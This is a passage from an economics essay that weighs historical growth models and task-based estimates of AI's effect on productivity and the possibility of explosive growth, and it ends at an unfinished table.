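Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. In his preferred model, world output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 250 with farming and about 145 with industry. If another transition shortened it by a similar factor, the economy would double every one to two weeks.

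Hanson admits that it's hard to see how an economy could grow that fast, and that growth may be close to fundamental limits. But he thinks similar predictions would have seemed just as fantastic before farming or industry, and he concludes that a dramatic acceleration within the next century is likely. He suggests computers that replace most human labour as one possible cause.

His estimate of one to two weeks is much less reliable than it looks, because it relies on two transitions between economic modes, plus an earlier one from the growth of animal brains. When Hanson fitted a simpler model with four modes, the next doubling time ranged from 18 days to 4 years. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is also doubtful, because it implies growth of 11.6% a year, which the world has never come close to sustaining. Hanson explained this in 2000 by saying that the industrial transition was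 only about half complete. But world output took the next 19 years to double, so growth has shown no sign of rising towards 11.6%.

### Roodman's power law

Roodman fitted a single curve to the whole period from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Leaving out a very small term for depreciation, it is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is GWP and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Roodman estimates that B is 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by 47% and the next doubling takes about a third less time.

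With GWP at its 2019 level, Roodman's estimates imply growth of about 7% a year. The next doubling would take about 8 years, and the three after it would take 5.5, 3.8 and 2.6 years. Because the doubling times keep shrinking in this way, their sum never exceeds about 25 years, so the curve reaches infinity within that time.

Roodman's full model includes random shocks, which stand for events such as plagues and lucky inventions. He explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that he hoped randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but in the model, the odds of avoiding it are about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

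Output can't become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread and the economy has a limited supply of energy. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy surged and then collapsed. He therefore treats the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could either grow explosively or crash. He considers AI the most plausible cause of explosive growth.

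In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a famous earlier forecast of this kind. They extrapolated two thousand years of population growth and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they seem to have chosen as a joke. The growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Roodman's own curve has the same problem with recent data, since actual growth in 2019 was about 3%, less than half of what the curve implies. When he used data only up to 2000, the median predicted date for output to reach infinity was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047. Using every year after 1950, instead of one year per decade, moves it to 2073.

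### The loop between people and ideas

Davidson's 2021 report offers one explanation for both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. For most of history, better farming methods produced more food, which allowed the population to grow. The larger population then came up with more ideas, including better farming methods.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* gives an example of how such a loop speeds up growth. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Because output is now four times as large, the next generation can add four units of each input instead of one. Each input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

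The loop broke in rich countries around 1880, when families began to have fewer children even as incomes rose, so extra output raised incomes rather than population. Davidson thinks growth then held steady because the rising number of researchers roughly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. World growth could still rise for several decades because population was growing quickly in poorer countries, many of which were also catching up.

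Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth is the ultimate source of the modern 2% trend. This implies that growth will slow as population growth does, so without major progress in AI he expects the trend to weaken and considers stagnation highly plausible. Roodman points out that this explanation is hard to reconcile with US history, because population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in output per person stayed nearly constant. The explanation could still be right if research grew for other reasons, such as a rising share of people becoming researchers, but that share can't rise forever.

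AI could restore the loop. Davidson imagines robots that can do any job a person can, at a lower cost. An economy with such robots could again turn extra output into extra workers, and factories could build them much faster than parents can raise children. More robots would produce more ideas and more output, including still more robots. He finds that, under realistic assumptions, this loop is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

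He concludes that explosive growth (above 30% a year) by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and gives it a probability of more than 10%. He multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that it then causes explosive growth. He made the first estimate before ChatGPT was released. Someone who now puts it at 90% and keeps one in three for the second would get 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, though they warn against placing much confidence in that figure.

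Economists in the survey that Davidson cites were far more sceptical. Their mean forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. But they rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10 on average. The survey included growth rates for the twentieth century but nothing about earlier acceleration or advanced AI, and its questions didn't cover outcomes they considered less than 10% likely. An average below 5% could also include a short boom, since eight years of 30% growth and 72 years of 2% growth average out at 4.5% a year.

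### Can the ancient record bear the weight?

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so Roodman multiplies rough population estimates by an assumed income per person, which he sets at $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier. For most dates before 1500, he assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. His data therefore show income falling slightly in the century of the Black Death, although historians think average income in Europe rose afterward.

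Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the sources of the population figures in an influential 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. As far as he could tell, the estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He found very little evidence that growth accelerated steadily before the industrial revolution. A single transition to faster growth in the centuries around it fits the data at least as well, and he concludes that history gives us less reason to expect another growth explosion than people often think.

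Roodman tested whether errors in the ancient data affect his result. Raising or lowering all the figures, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050. This suggests that errors in a single direction would have little effect on the date. The test doesn't cover the possibility that some estimates are much too high and others much too low, which could create or hide an acceleration.

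Roodman's results also give Garfinkel's interpretation some support. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Compared with what the model projected from earlier data, output was also unusually high in 1870 and 1913, and has been unusually low in recent decades. One would expect this pattern if industrialisation had been a single large jump.

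Paul Christiano, who proposed the test for slow takeoff, defended continuous acceleration in a reply to Garfinkel. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show much. But he argued that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better, and that a model with separate jumps needs more parameters to fit the same history. Roodman also commented on Garfinkel's post, saying that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output, which would make B equal to 1, though any B above zero still leads to infinity. He conceded that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and that these may all be over. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth.

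One piece of evidence for the population loop doesn't require an estimate of growth in the ancient world. Kremer compared five regions that had little or no contact for thousands of years. Their order by technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by population in 10,000 BCE. Two random orderings of five regions have a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly. But Davidson notes that geography might explain part of the result, because Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

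Even if growth did change in separate jumps, the base rate depends on whether one counts in years or in doublings of output. Two jumps in 12,000 years, to farming and to industry, would suggest about a 2% chance of another in any given century. Hanson instead counts doublings. Output doubled about eight times under farming and has already doubled more than nine times under industry, so by his count the next jump is overdue. His method makes more sense if larger economies are more likely to discover new ways of growing, but two jumps are too few to test that.

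### What 30% growth would require

A simpler objection is that 30% annual growth is far outside anything people have experienced. According to Vox, the economist Ben Jones of Northwestern University has noted that a typical American is about 100 times richer than people were when everyone lived near starvation. At 30% growth per person, incomes would rise another hundredfold in less than 18 years and about 700-fold in 25 years (Vox says 1,000).

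Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have failed in the past. Growth of 0.3% was unprecedented in 1400, and so was 3% when the world first reached it. This is a good reason not to treat the historical maximum as a limit. But people had centuries to adapt to those increases. Davidson himself also thinks the lack of warning signs in economic statistics makes explosive growth unlikely before about 2040.

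The fastest sustained national growth Davidson cites is China's, which averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018. He uses it to argue that a large human economy can already grow a third as fast as his threshold. China's growth shows that a huge country can build factories, train workers and move people into cities very quickly.

China's rapid growth is a poor precedent for growth at the frontier because China was mostly adopting technology that richer countries already had. Catch-up growth tends to fade as the gap closes, as it did in Japan. If a country starts with a tenth of the frontier's income per person and grows 9% a year while the frontier grows 2%, it catches up in about 35 years and then has to rely on new ideas for growth.

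The world as a whole has no richer economy to copy, but AI could create a similar backlog of unused technology by producing new designs much faster than people could use them. China's experience would then be a better guide to how quickly construction and training could keep up, though it would still be evidence for growth of about 10% a year, not 30%.

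## Estimating a ten-year boost from the tasks AI can do

Most mainstream forecasts of AI's effect on growth start from the tasks people do at work. Economists estimate which tasks AI can make cheaper and by how much, then add up the savings. The productivity economists Haskel and Corrado call this "task accounting". They cite estimates of 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year over the next decade, a nearly thirtyfold range. Most of that range comes from a few inputs, and a reader can check their effect with a calculator.

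### Hulten's theorem

Suppose legal work makes up 2% of an economy's costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce everything it produced before with 0.2% fewer resources, and it can use the freed resources to make something else. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 and which gave the 18% gain in the first section, turns this into a general rule:

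gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy affected × cost saving there

If AI affects many tasks, the total effect is the sum of this product across those tasks. The theorem assumes competitive markets and is exact only for very small changes.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He breaks the formula into four inputs:

- **Exposure.** About 20% of US work, weighted by wages, consists of tasks that AI could affect. The ratings come from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to help judge each task.
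- **Profitability.** Firms could profitably use AI for 23% of the exposed tasks within ten years. For the rest, AI would cost more than it saves.
- **Labour savings.** AI cuts labour costs by 27% in the tasks where firms use it, the average result of two experiments.
- **Labour's share.** Labour accounts for about 57% of the cost of these tasks, and the saving applies only to that part.

Multiplying the first two gives 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, so AI affects 4.6% of tasks. Multiplying that by 0.27 and 0.57 gives a TFP gain of 0.71%, the figure in Acemoglu's April 2024 draft. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024), uses labour shares for individual industries, which lower the average overall cost saving from about 15.4% (0.27 × 0.57) to 14.4%. The gain is then 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66%.

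Both figures are totals for the whole decade, so the yearly gain is about 0.07 points. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warned that the draft is easy to misread as predicting 0.71 points a year, a figure the post treats as plausible.

The 23% is probably the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision tasks, such as inspecting products with a camera, and reflects costs at the time. Language models cost much less to adapt to a new task, and their prices have since fallen very quickly. Acemoglu tested cheaper computer chips and, separately, a larger saving from an experiment with programmers, but his estimate rose only to about 0.9%.

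Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high. The experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn because there is a clear measure of success. Harder tasks, such as deciding which of two job applicants would fit better into a team, depend heavily on context. AI mostly learns these by imitating people, so he expects smaller gains. He estimates that at most 73% of exposed tasks are easy and assumes that the gain in hard tasks is a quarter as large. The average gain is then 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 80% of the original, which lowers the total to 0.53%. He admits that these assumptions are speculative.

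He also worries that AI will create harmful new work, such as online manipulation and computer attacks, which adds to GDP but makes people worse off. He uses numbers from a study of social media, in which $53 of monthly revenue per user came with $19 of harm. At that ratio, a 2% rise in GDP from harmful activities would reduce welfare by about 0.72%. This is a reason to distrust GDP as a measure of AI's benefits, but it doesn't reduce AI's effect on measured growth.

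### How the same formula gives larger answers

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, keep Acemoglu's formula but raise exposure to 60%, the profitable share to 50% and the labour saving to 40%. This increases the estimated boost to 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's 0.66% is the total for all ten years, so their estimate is about ten times his.

The table starts from Acemoglu's draft and changes one input at a time. The last three rows use Goldman Sachs's assumptions, although the bank itself uses a different method.

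| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Calculation | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 0.7% |
| Exposure of 60% | 0.60 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 2.1% |
| Profitable share of 50% | 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 1.5% |
| Labour saving of 40% | 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.40 × 0.57 | 1.0% |
| All three (Aghion and Bunel) | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 | 6.8% |
| Saving applies to all costs (OECD) | 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 | 1.2% |
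| Adoption of 60% (OECD, fast) | 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 1.8% |
| AI affects 25% of work | 0.25 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 3.8% |
| AI saves the whole labour cost | 0.20 × 0.23 × 1.00 × 0.57 | 2.6% |
| Both (similar to Goldman Sachs) | 0.25 × 1.00 × 0.57 | 14% |

Exposure accounts for the largest part of the difference between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, and it's also where Aghion and Bunel's case is weakest. Their 60% comes from a study that rates the abilities a job needs instead of its individual tasks. A job can need many abilities that AI has and still consist mostly of tasks that AI can't speed up. They have a better argument for raising the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to do with AI, because computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year. At that rate, the vision study that Acemoglu used implies that this share would reach about half within ten years.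 If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80%.

Both estimates also treat a rise in productivity as an equal percentage fall in cost. If a worker produces 40% more per hour, each unit takes 1/1.4 of the old time, so the labour saving is 29%. Using 29% would lower Aghion and Bunel's total from 6.8% to about 5%. Some of the experiments measured time saved directly and need no correction, so the right figure is probably in between.

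In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also account for differences between industries. They estimate that AI could affect 50–80% of tasks in fields such as finance and software, but only about 10–30% in farming, mining and construction. They assume a 30% saving and apply it to capital as well as labour, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a desk and a computer. They expect 30% to about 60% of US firms to use AI regularly in their core work by 2034, depending on whether it spreads as slowly as electricity or as fast as mobile phones. With 60% adoption and half of all tasks exposed, the formula gives 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.30, or 9% over ten years, close to the top of their US range.

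Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could do up to a quarter of current work. If AI did all of it at almost no cost, the formula would give a gain of 14%, close to the 15% rise in productivity that the bank expects over about ten years. Those ten years start only once AI is in widespread use, so the estimate isn't necessarily a forecast for the next ten years. According to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), the bank's analysts found that past productivity booms began about 20 years after the original breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology.

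### The estimates in the same units

Comparisons of these forecasts often mix different quantities. One column in Cunningham's table contains Acemoglu's estimate for TFP, Goldman Sachs's for labour productivity and one for GDP from economists at the Bank for International Settlements. The BIS estimate isn't independent, because the economists took 1.5 points of extra productivity growth from earlier work, including Goldman Sachs's, and calculated what would follow. Cunningham gives the consulting firm McKinsey's estimate as 0.1–0.6 points a year, while Acemoglu quotes 1.5–3.4 points of GDP growth. The higher range includes other automation technologies as well as AI.

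The table below gives every estimate in percentage points a year. Where a source gives only one of the two measures, the other is marked "about" and is calculated using the same assumption that labour productivity rises 1.5 times as much as TFP. The figures for Penn Wharton (a budget research group), the IMF, the European Central Bank (ECB) and Goldman Sachs come from Cunningham's summaries.

| Estimate | Region | TFP | Labour productivity |
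|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US | 0.07 | 0.09–0.12 |
| Acemoglu, allowing for hard tasks | US | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | US | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| IMF economists, 2025 | Europe | 0.2 | about 0.3 |
| ECB paper, 2025 | Euro area | 0.3 | about 0.45 |
| OECD, 2024 | US | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| OECD, 2025 | US and UK | about 0.3–0.9 | 0.4–1.3 |
| OECD, 2025 | Italy and Japan | about 0.1–0.5 | 0.2–0.8 |
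| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | Developed countries | 0.68 | about 1.0 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from history | Developed countries | about 0.5–0.9 | 0.8–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US | about 1.0 | 1.5 |

The estimate from history uses past technology booms instead of Hulten's theorem. Aghion and Bunel measure how much labour productivity growth rose when electricity spread through Europe in the 1920s (from 1.8% to 3.1% a year) and when computers and the internet spread through the United States after 1995 (from 1.4% to 2.2%). Both booms ended, and growth afterwards was slower than before they began. Aghion and Bunel expect the gain from automating tasks to be temporary too.

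Haskel and Corrado instead base their estimate on firms' investment in software, data and similar assets. Their central estimate is that AI adds up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute where Haskel gave a talk. The US figure is within the OECD's range, which is reassuring because the methods differ.

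None of these estimates comes close to explosive growth. Adding Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points to the usual 2% growth in output per person gives 3.5% a year, which would be excellent for a decade but wouldn't meet any of the numerical thresholds for transformative AI in the second section. The OECD economists compare their own estimates with the computer boom of the 1990s, when information technology added 1–1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth.

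### Updating the inputs

Most of these inputs describe AI systems from 2023 or early 2024. Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks by what language models could do in 2023, with or without extra software. GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74% on GDPval suggests exposure has risen since. The much lower scores on the Remote Labor Index don't rule that out, because AI can speed up part of a project without finishing it. Neither benchmark gives a new value for the formula.

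*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) provides more direct evidence on savings. In its experiments with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, AI raised efficiency by about 81%, three times the 27% Acemoglu used. Treating the 81% as a cost saving, as Acemoglu does with his 27%, would raise his draft estimate from 0.7% to 2.1%. If it is instead a gain in output per hour, the labour saving is 45% and the estimate is only 1.2%.

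In the experiments, each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by another 8%. If that continued for ten years, a task that takes an hour with today's AI would take about 26 minutes. That would be a large gain, but part of it could be lost before it reached customers, as happened with the extra code on GitHub.

*AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic put records of how people use its AI model Claude into the same kind of calculation and got 0.7–1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Usage records show which tasks people actually bring to AI, but they come from people who chose to use it, probably for tasks where they expected it to help most, so the savings may not apply to everyone else's work.

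AI has spread quickly since the first estimates. In 2024, official statistics put adoption at 5–15% of firms in most countries. The US Census Bureau's measure was 22% as reported in August 2026, and if it keeps rising at its recent pace, it will pass 30% around the start of 2028. The OECD's slow scenario has adoption at 30% in 2034, but the two measures aren't directly comparable because the OECD counts only regular use in core business functions.

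The OECD economists have raised the upper end of their estimates more than once. *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) put the gain in US TFP growth at 0.25–0.6 points a year. The following spring, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) put it at 0.3–0.7. A later version of *Miracle or Myth* gives 0.3–0.9, according to the abstract reprinted by the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か*. Acemoglu has revised his estimate only once, from 0.71% down to 0.66%, to correct the labour shares rather than to use newer evidence about AI. With a 45% labour saving, a profitable share of 50% and exposure of 40%, his formula gives a gain of about 5% over ten years, or half a point a year. This rough illustration suggests that his estimate is now too low even on his own method.

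### Where the formula stops working

Hulten's theorem works well for Acemoglu's inputs because the change is small. For larger changes, the result depends on how easily the economy can replace expensive tasks with cheap ones. If tasks with a share s of total costs become cheaper by a fraction c, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the new cost of a unit of output (with the old cost equal to 1) is

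[(1 − s) + s × (1 − c)^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

and the gain in TFP is 1 divided by this cost, minus 1. The next table compares Acemoglu's draft inputs with a case in which half of all work becomes 90% cheaper.

| Method | 4.6% of work, 15.4% cheaper | 50% of work, 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Hulten's formula | 0.7% | 45% |
| Elasticity of 0 | 0.7% | 82% |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 0.7% | 131% |
| Elasticity of 1 | 0.8% | 216% |
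| Elasticity of 2 | 0.8% | 450% |

In the small case, all the methods agree to within about 0.1 points. In the large one, Hulten's formula is too low even if tasks can't replace each other at all. The economy saves 45% of its resources, but using them to produce more of everything raises output by 1/0.55 − 1, or 82%. Any further gain depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which doesn't appear in Hulten's formula.

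These figures assume that workers and capital can move freely to where they are most useful. If they can't, and people don't want much more of the products that become cheaper, the gains shrink. Filippucci and colleagues find that this would happen if AI's benefits stayed concentrated in a few industries, because the slow-growing industries would then make up more of GDP. Combining AI with robots would reduce this loss by spreading the gains across more industries.

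The task method also counts the saving from each task only once. Jones and Tonetti point out that firms normally switch from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in their historical data. At 3 points a year, the task would cost about 26% less after ten years than if a person still did it, and about 59% less after thirty. Acemoglu leaves out further improvements in tasks that machines already do, because he thinks generative AI mostly affects tasks other than those that earlier software and robots took over.

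Investment can add to the effect on GDP. Acemoglu first assumes that capital grows in proportion to TFP, since firms that use generative AI don't seem to need huge investments. This gives a GDP gain of 0.93–1.16% over ten years. If firms invest as much as they did with earlier automation, the upper bound rises to 1.4–1.56%. Welfare rises by less than output, because people have to consume less to pay for the investment. Neither estimate allows for AI systems that do the work of additional people, which could make investment worthwhile for much longer.

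New products are missing too, since nobody can work out the saving on a task that doesn't exist yet. The largest omission may be AI's effect on research. Acemoglu leaves it out because he thinks AI is unlikely to transform science on a large scale within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also leave it out, but they expect AI to help researchers find new ideas and to raise productivity growth permanently, by an amount they don't try to estimate.

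## Modelling growth when machines can do most tasks

In the ten-year estimates, people still do most of the work, but forecasts of 30% growth usually assume that machines will eventually do nearly all of it. That assumption changes what limits the economy.

### An economy that runs on machines

In the growth model of the first section, capital has diminishing returns because each machine needs somebody to use it. Suppose instead that machines can do every job, including building more machines. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, so output is proportional to capital:

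Y = a × K

where a is how much one unit of capital produces in a year. If s is again the share of output invested and δ the share of capital lost to wear, output and capital both grow at

growth rate = s × a − δ

If an economy invests 25% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, it grows 3.3% a year when a, the yearly output per unit of capital, is one third, and 20% when a is 1. Jones and Tonetti set the US capital stock at 2.5 times yearly output, which makes a about 0.4 today. At that value, a fully automated economy would grow only 5% a year. It could sustain that rate without more workers or better technology, but 30% growth would require each unit of capital to produce 3.5 times as much as it does now.

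Whether growth could reach 30% a year depends on the cost of a machine that replaces a worker. Erdil and Besiroglu start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At the prices they used, enough computing for one AI worker would cost about $15,000. If that worker produced as much as the average American, *a*, the yearly output per dollar of capital, would be about 1.5, and investing 20% of output would give 30% growth before subtracting wear. Chips wear out fast, but even if the economy lost 30% of its capital every year, it could still grow by 30% if it invested 40% of output, as some East Asian countries have done.

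The brain estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. At 10¹⁶ calculations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and *a* falls to 0.3, which is worse than today. Computing prices halve about every two and a half years in the data Erdil and Besiroglu cite, so about eight years of progress would offset a tenfold increase in the computation needed.

A bigger problem is that the $15,000 doesn't include a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an industrial robot for jobs such as spot welding at around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, their formula would put *a* at about 0.36, and an economy that invested 25% of its output would grow roughly 4% a year after 5% depreciation. That is too pessimistic, since many jobs need only a computer and robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them. Still, the case for 30% growth depends at least as much on the price of physical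 work as on how capable AI becomes.

The number of chips matters too. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers if software were as capable and efficient as the brain. The stock of chips has been doubling every ten months. At that pace, in a little over three years it could run 165 million AI researchers, as many as there are workers in the US labour force.

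### What holds across models

Trammell and Korinek's review (*Annual Review of Economics*, 2026) compares many models of this kind. In almost all of them, once machines can replace people closely enough in production (an elasticity above 1), growth speeds up dramatically and labour's share of income falls towards zero. This doesn't require AI to automate research, and automating research might not produce explosive growth by itself. If technology also keeps raising *a*, growth becomes superexponential, with the number of robots doubling in one year and tripling in the next, for example.

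Trammell and Korinek find that even if people save and invest less as they get richer, saving can't fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration under standard assumptions about how people trade off present and future consumption. A high a also means a high return on savings, which encourages people to save.

The acceleration doesn't require a sudden breakthrough either. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs $300,000 a year and never gets cheaper. Nobody would use it to replace a worker who costs $60,000 a year, but if wages grow 2% a year, that worker will cost $300,000 after about 81 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably come at some point, even if nothing in current data suggests that it is near.

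They find an exception to the falling labour share. Machines might replace people in making other machines but not in making consumer goods, where the elasticity could stay at exactly 1. If capital then grew 20% a year and had an exponent of one third in consumer goods, consumption would grow 6.7% a year while workers in that sector kept two thirds of its income. A steady labour share is therefore weaker evidence against a coming boom than Nordhaus's tests suggest, although the exception holds only if the elasticity in consumer goods is exactly 1.

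Wages are much harder to predict. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, adding machines leaves wages unchanged. If people are even slightly different from machines, abundant machines make people's work more valuable, much as immigrants with different skills can raise the total pay of existing workers. But wages can fall if investors fund robots instead of the tools people use, or if people and machines compete for scarce land.

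### When some tasks still need people

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed the best-known model of partial automation, which Trammell and Korinek restate. In their model, machines can do some tasks, only people can do the rest, and the tasks are weak links, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. Each time machines take over another task, the existing machines are spread over more tasks and workers can concentrate on fewer, so automation acts like an increase in workers' productivity.

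Uneven productivity growth leads to what economists call Baumol's cost disease. A nursery worker looks after about as many children as one did fifty years ago, while a factory worker makes far more goods. Nurseries still have to raise pay to keep staff from leaving for better-paid jobs, so childcare becomes more expensive relative to goods. People spend a growing share of their income on it, and total growth increasingly depends on work whose productivity hardly rises.

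In Jones and Tonetti's data, the share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, because computer prices fell faster than computer use grew.

Conversable Economist relates weak links to the "O-ring" theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones warns that weak links can slow AI's benefits while speeding up its risks. An AI system superhuman only at software couldn't transform the economy, but someone could use it to hack the financial system.

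Bottlenecks still leave room for a lot of growth. If a share f of all tasks becomes free, and the workers who did them move to the remaining tasks, output is multiplied by

(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity between tasks. With σ = 0.5 and half of all tasks free, output rises fourfold. Part of the gain comes from doubling the number of workers on each remaining task. The rest comes from having unlimited amounts of everything else, which at this elasticity doubles output again.

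The growth rate depends on how long this takes. A fourfold rise is 15% a year over ten years, 7% over twenty and 2% over seventy. The last figure helps explain how centuries of automation could coexist with steady growth. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, people lose half their tasks in about 70 years, and the economy grows 2% a year throughout.

The formula ignores limits on capital. If machines could do only ten times the original amount of each automated task, output would rise 3.3-fold instead of fourfold. At four times the original amount, it would rise 2.7-fold. Korinek and Donghyun Suh have studied what happens if firms learn to automate tasks faster than they can build the machines. People and machines then do the same tasks, and an extra machine is as useful as an extra worker. The economy is short of machines, so its growth again depends on s × a − δ. Simulations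 such as Epoch AI's GATE represent the supply of machines in more detail.

How easily people change jobs also makes a large difference. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI did unlimited cognitive work for free in tasks that now make up a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by just under a fifth. But their calculation doesn't move the freed workers and equipment to the remaining tasks. If it did, the formula above would give a gain of 78%. The smaller figure is a better guide to the first few years, because an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician. Anthropic's scenario model includes workers' search for new jobs.

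### Jones and Tonetti's evidence and simulations

Jones and Tonetti estimated the past pace of automation by combining official accounts for US private business from 1950 to 2023 with data on farming, computers, cars, shops and software. No official series records which tasks machines do, so they had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list around 100 to 150 essential tasks for each part of the economy and estimate when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

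Jones and Tonetti then compare how fast machines and people have improved at individual tasks. In private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of TFP growth since then would not have happened.

These results depend heavily on the language model's judgements. If automation actually happened at half the estimated pace, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Machines might still have improved much faster than people, but the data would no longer be enough to establish that.

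Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3, which they take from a survey of research on substitution between capital and labour. Other studies they cite put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.4–0.7, and Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45–0.87. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are too high for their purpose because they include firms switching tasks from people to machines, which the elasticity between tasks excludes. If machines did 90% of tasks for free, the formula above would multiply output by 27 with an elasticity of 0.3 and by about 2,150 with 0.7.

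In two simulations of the future, automation also speeds up the search for new ideas. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. It makes no visible difference for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people always keep 3% of tasks. We therefore couldn't tell from ordinary growth data which of these futures we were in until it had nearly arrived.

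The long-run growth rate in this simulation is surprisingly high. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback between automation, output and new ideas in a number Φ. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, growth eventually settles at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. Their estimate of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19% a year, while 0.90 would give 9%. Nobody can measure Φ that precisely. The economy moves towards its long-run rate so slowly, however, that the difference would hardly matter this century.

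Their other simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. US productivity has grown at only about half the simulation's starting rate since 2019, so the economy isn't on this path yet.

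The exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. The March 2026 draft is marked preliminary, and its minimum gap between machines and people across industries is 3 points, down from 5 in an earlier abstract by Jones and Tonetti. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) puts growth in their fastest scenario at 13% by 2040.

### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

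Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that AI researchers and economists often disagree about growth because they disagree about weak links. But one can accept weak links and still expect explosive growth. Bayesian Investor, for example, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because of earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti assume.

The bottleneck formula shows why the speed of automation matters so much. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and machines take over one percentage point of the original tasks every year.

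| Tasks people still do | Growth that year |
|---|---|
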